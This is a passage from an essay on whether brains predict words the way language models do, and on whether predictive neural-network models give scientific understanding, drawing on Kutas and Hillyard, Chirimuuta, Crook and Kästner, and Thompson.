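People also seem to anticipate words. In a 1980 experiment, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded electrical activity on people's scalps as they read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". About 400 milliseconds after the odd final word appeared, it produced a larger negative voltage than a word that fit the sentence. Later experiments found that the size of this response depends on how predictable a word is, even among words that make sense.

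This does not quite show that the brain had made a prediction, since an unexpected word may just be harder to fit into the sentence afterwards. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used electrodes to record from the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They found that the signals carried information about a word before the speaker said it. After the word began, the signals reflected how surprising it was, as measured with GPT-2 using the same quantity as the pre-training loss.

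The early signals have another possible explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so a brain that was only processing "peanut" would carry some information about "butter". To show that the brain had predicted "butter", researchers have to rule out that the signal comes from the meaning of "peanut". Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth raise a similar problem in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* They argue that models trained to predict words may match brain data because the models have learned features useful for many language tasks, not because the brain also predicts the next word.

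The experiments make it plausible that brains do some form of prediction, but they do not show that brains predict in the same way as language models. A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, and nobody has found a corresponding list in the brain. People also learn language from far less text than models do, and they learn it while seeing, touching and wanting things. Two systems can give identical answers by different methods, as the clock and pizza networks do. If the likeness between brains and models is real, it is at Marr's computational level, and we would still have to discover the algorithms that each uses.

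### Predicting a neuron and understanding it

Neuroscientists now use neural networks to predict what neurons will do, and philosophers disagree about whether this helps anyone understand the brain. Earlier models offered both prediction and understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model, which describes a neuron's spike with four variables and a few parameters.

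Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that the goals have come apart. Her main example is the motor cortex, from which a computer can read signals to move a robotic arm. An early method assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction dᵢ and fires most when the person intends to move that way. If rᵢ is its firing rate, then

intended movement = Σ rᵢ dᵢ.

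Suppose a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times. The arm should move mostly down, about 14 degrees to the left. It is easy to see that it would move further to the left if the second neuron fired faster. Researchers used this method of predicting movement from firing rates for nearly three decades, although its assumptions are false.

A recurrent neural network trained on recordings controls movement better, but its users cannot make this sort of forecast without running it. Chirimuuta, following the philosopher Henk de Regt, treats the ability to forecast without running the model as a test of whether a theory is intelligible. She finds the same pattern in the visual system, where simple models that add up light in different places predict responses to dots and bars, but only complicated networks predict responses to natural scenes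 well. She doubts that reverse engineering would remove the trade-off. Even if researchers could write down the function such a network had learned, it would contain too many nonlinear terms for anyone to see the effect of changing one.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from using it to understand the brain. They imagine that some behaviour depends on five factors. Bob perfectly understands a model that includes two of them. Alice has a model that includes all five, but she ignores one and makes mistakes with the others. If her predictions are still better than Bob's, they say, she understands the behaviour better.

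This example is not very convincing, because Chirimuuta's point is that better prediction may come without understanding. Their working-memory example is better. Researchers trained networks to remember items, some with connections that change briefly after use and some without. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changing connections were less impaired by losing some connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. Although the networks were complicated, comparing them supported a specific hypothesis about what these brief changes do. The difficulty Chirimuuta identifies with individual models is real, but it need not stop neuroscientists from learning about the brain by experimenting with such models.

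That reply is harder to use for language models, because the network itself is what needs explaining. A neuroscientist who trains a network to imitate the motor cortex is using it as a tool to explain the brain, but someone who asks how Claude adds 36 and 59 has no answer if the network stays opaque.

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) calls neural networks completely transparent in one sense, because researchers can read all their parameters and activity. She argues that if something still seems to be missing, it is because researchers have further goals. She also warns against assuming that the true explanation of a brain or a network must be simple. Explanations that feel satisfying can be wrong, and an explanation that seems unintelligible now may become easier to use as scientists develop better concepts and tools.

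### A difference of principle or of access

People defined the calculation that a language model performs, so they know which numbers they need to recompute it. Nobody has a corresponding list for a brain, so recomputing one would take more than better instruments. The failures with the worm and the fly's Usnea neurons came partly from chemical signals missing from the wiring diagram, and researchers could learn only by experiment that these signals mattered. Even a complete recording of every spike might leave out something that affects behaviour.

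For an algorithmic explanation, brains and language models seem to differ in how much access researchers have to their internals, which is a matter of degree. Researchers explained how flies groom their antennae without recording every neuron. Jonas and Kording did not explain how a chip works, even though they recorded every transistor. Outsiders have less access to the internals of a commercial model such as GPT-4 than biologists have to a fly's grooming circuit.

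Full access makes a short explanation much easier to find and test, but does not guarantee that one exists. Lillicrap and Kording's worry about facts such as those about balloons applies to any system that has to store them, whether in synapses or weights. The evidence from brains does not rule out an algorithm people could understand, and a language model may lack one even though every weight can be read.
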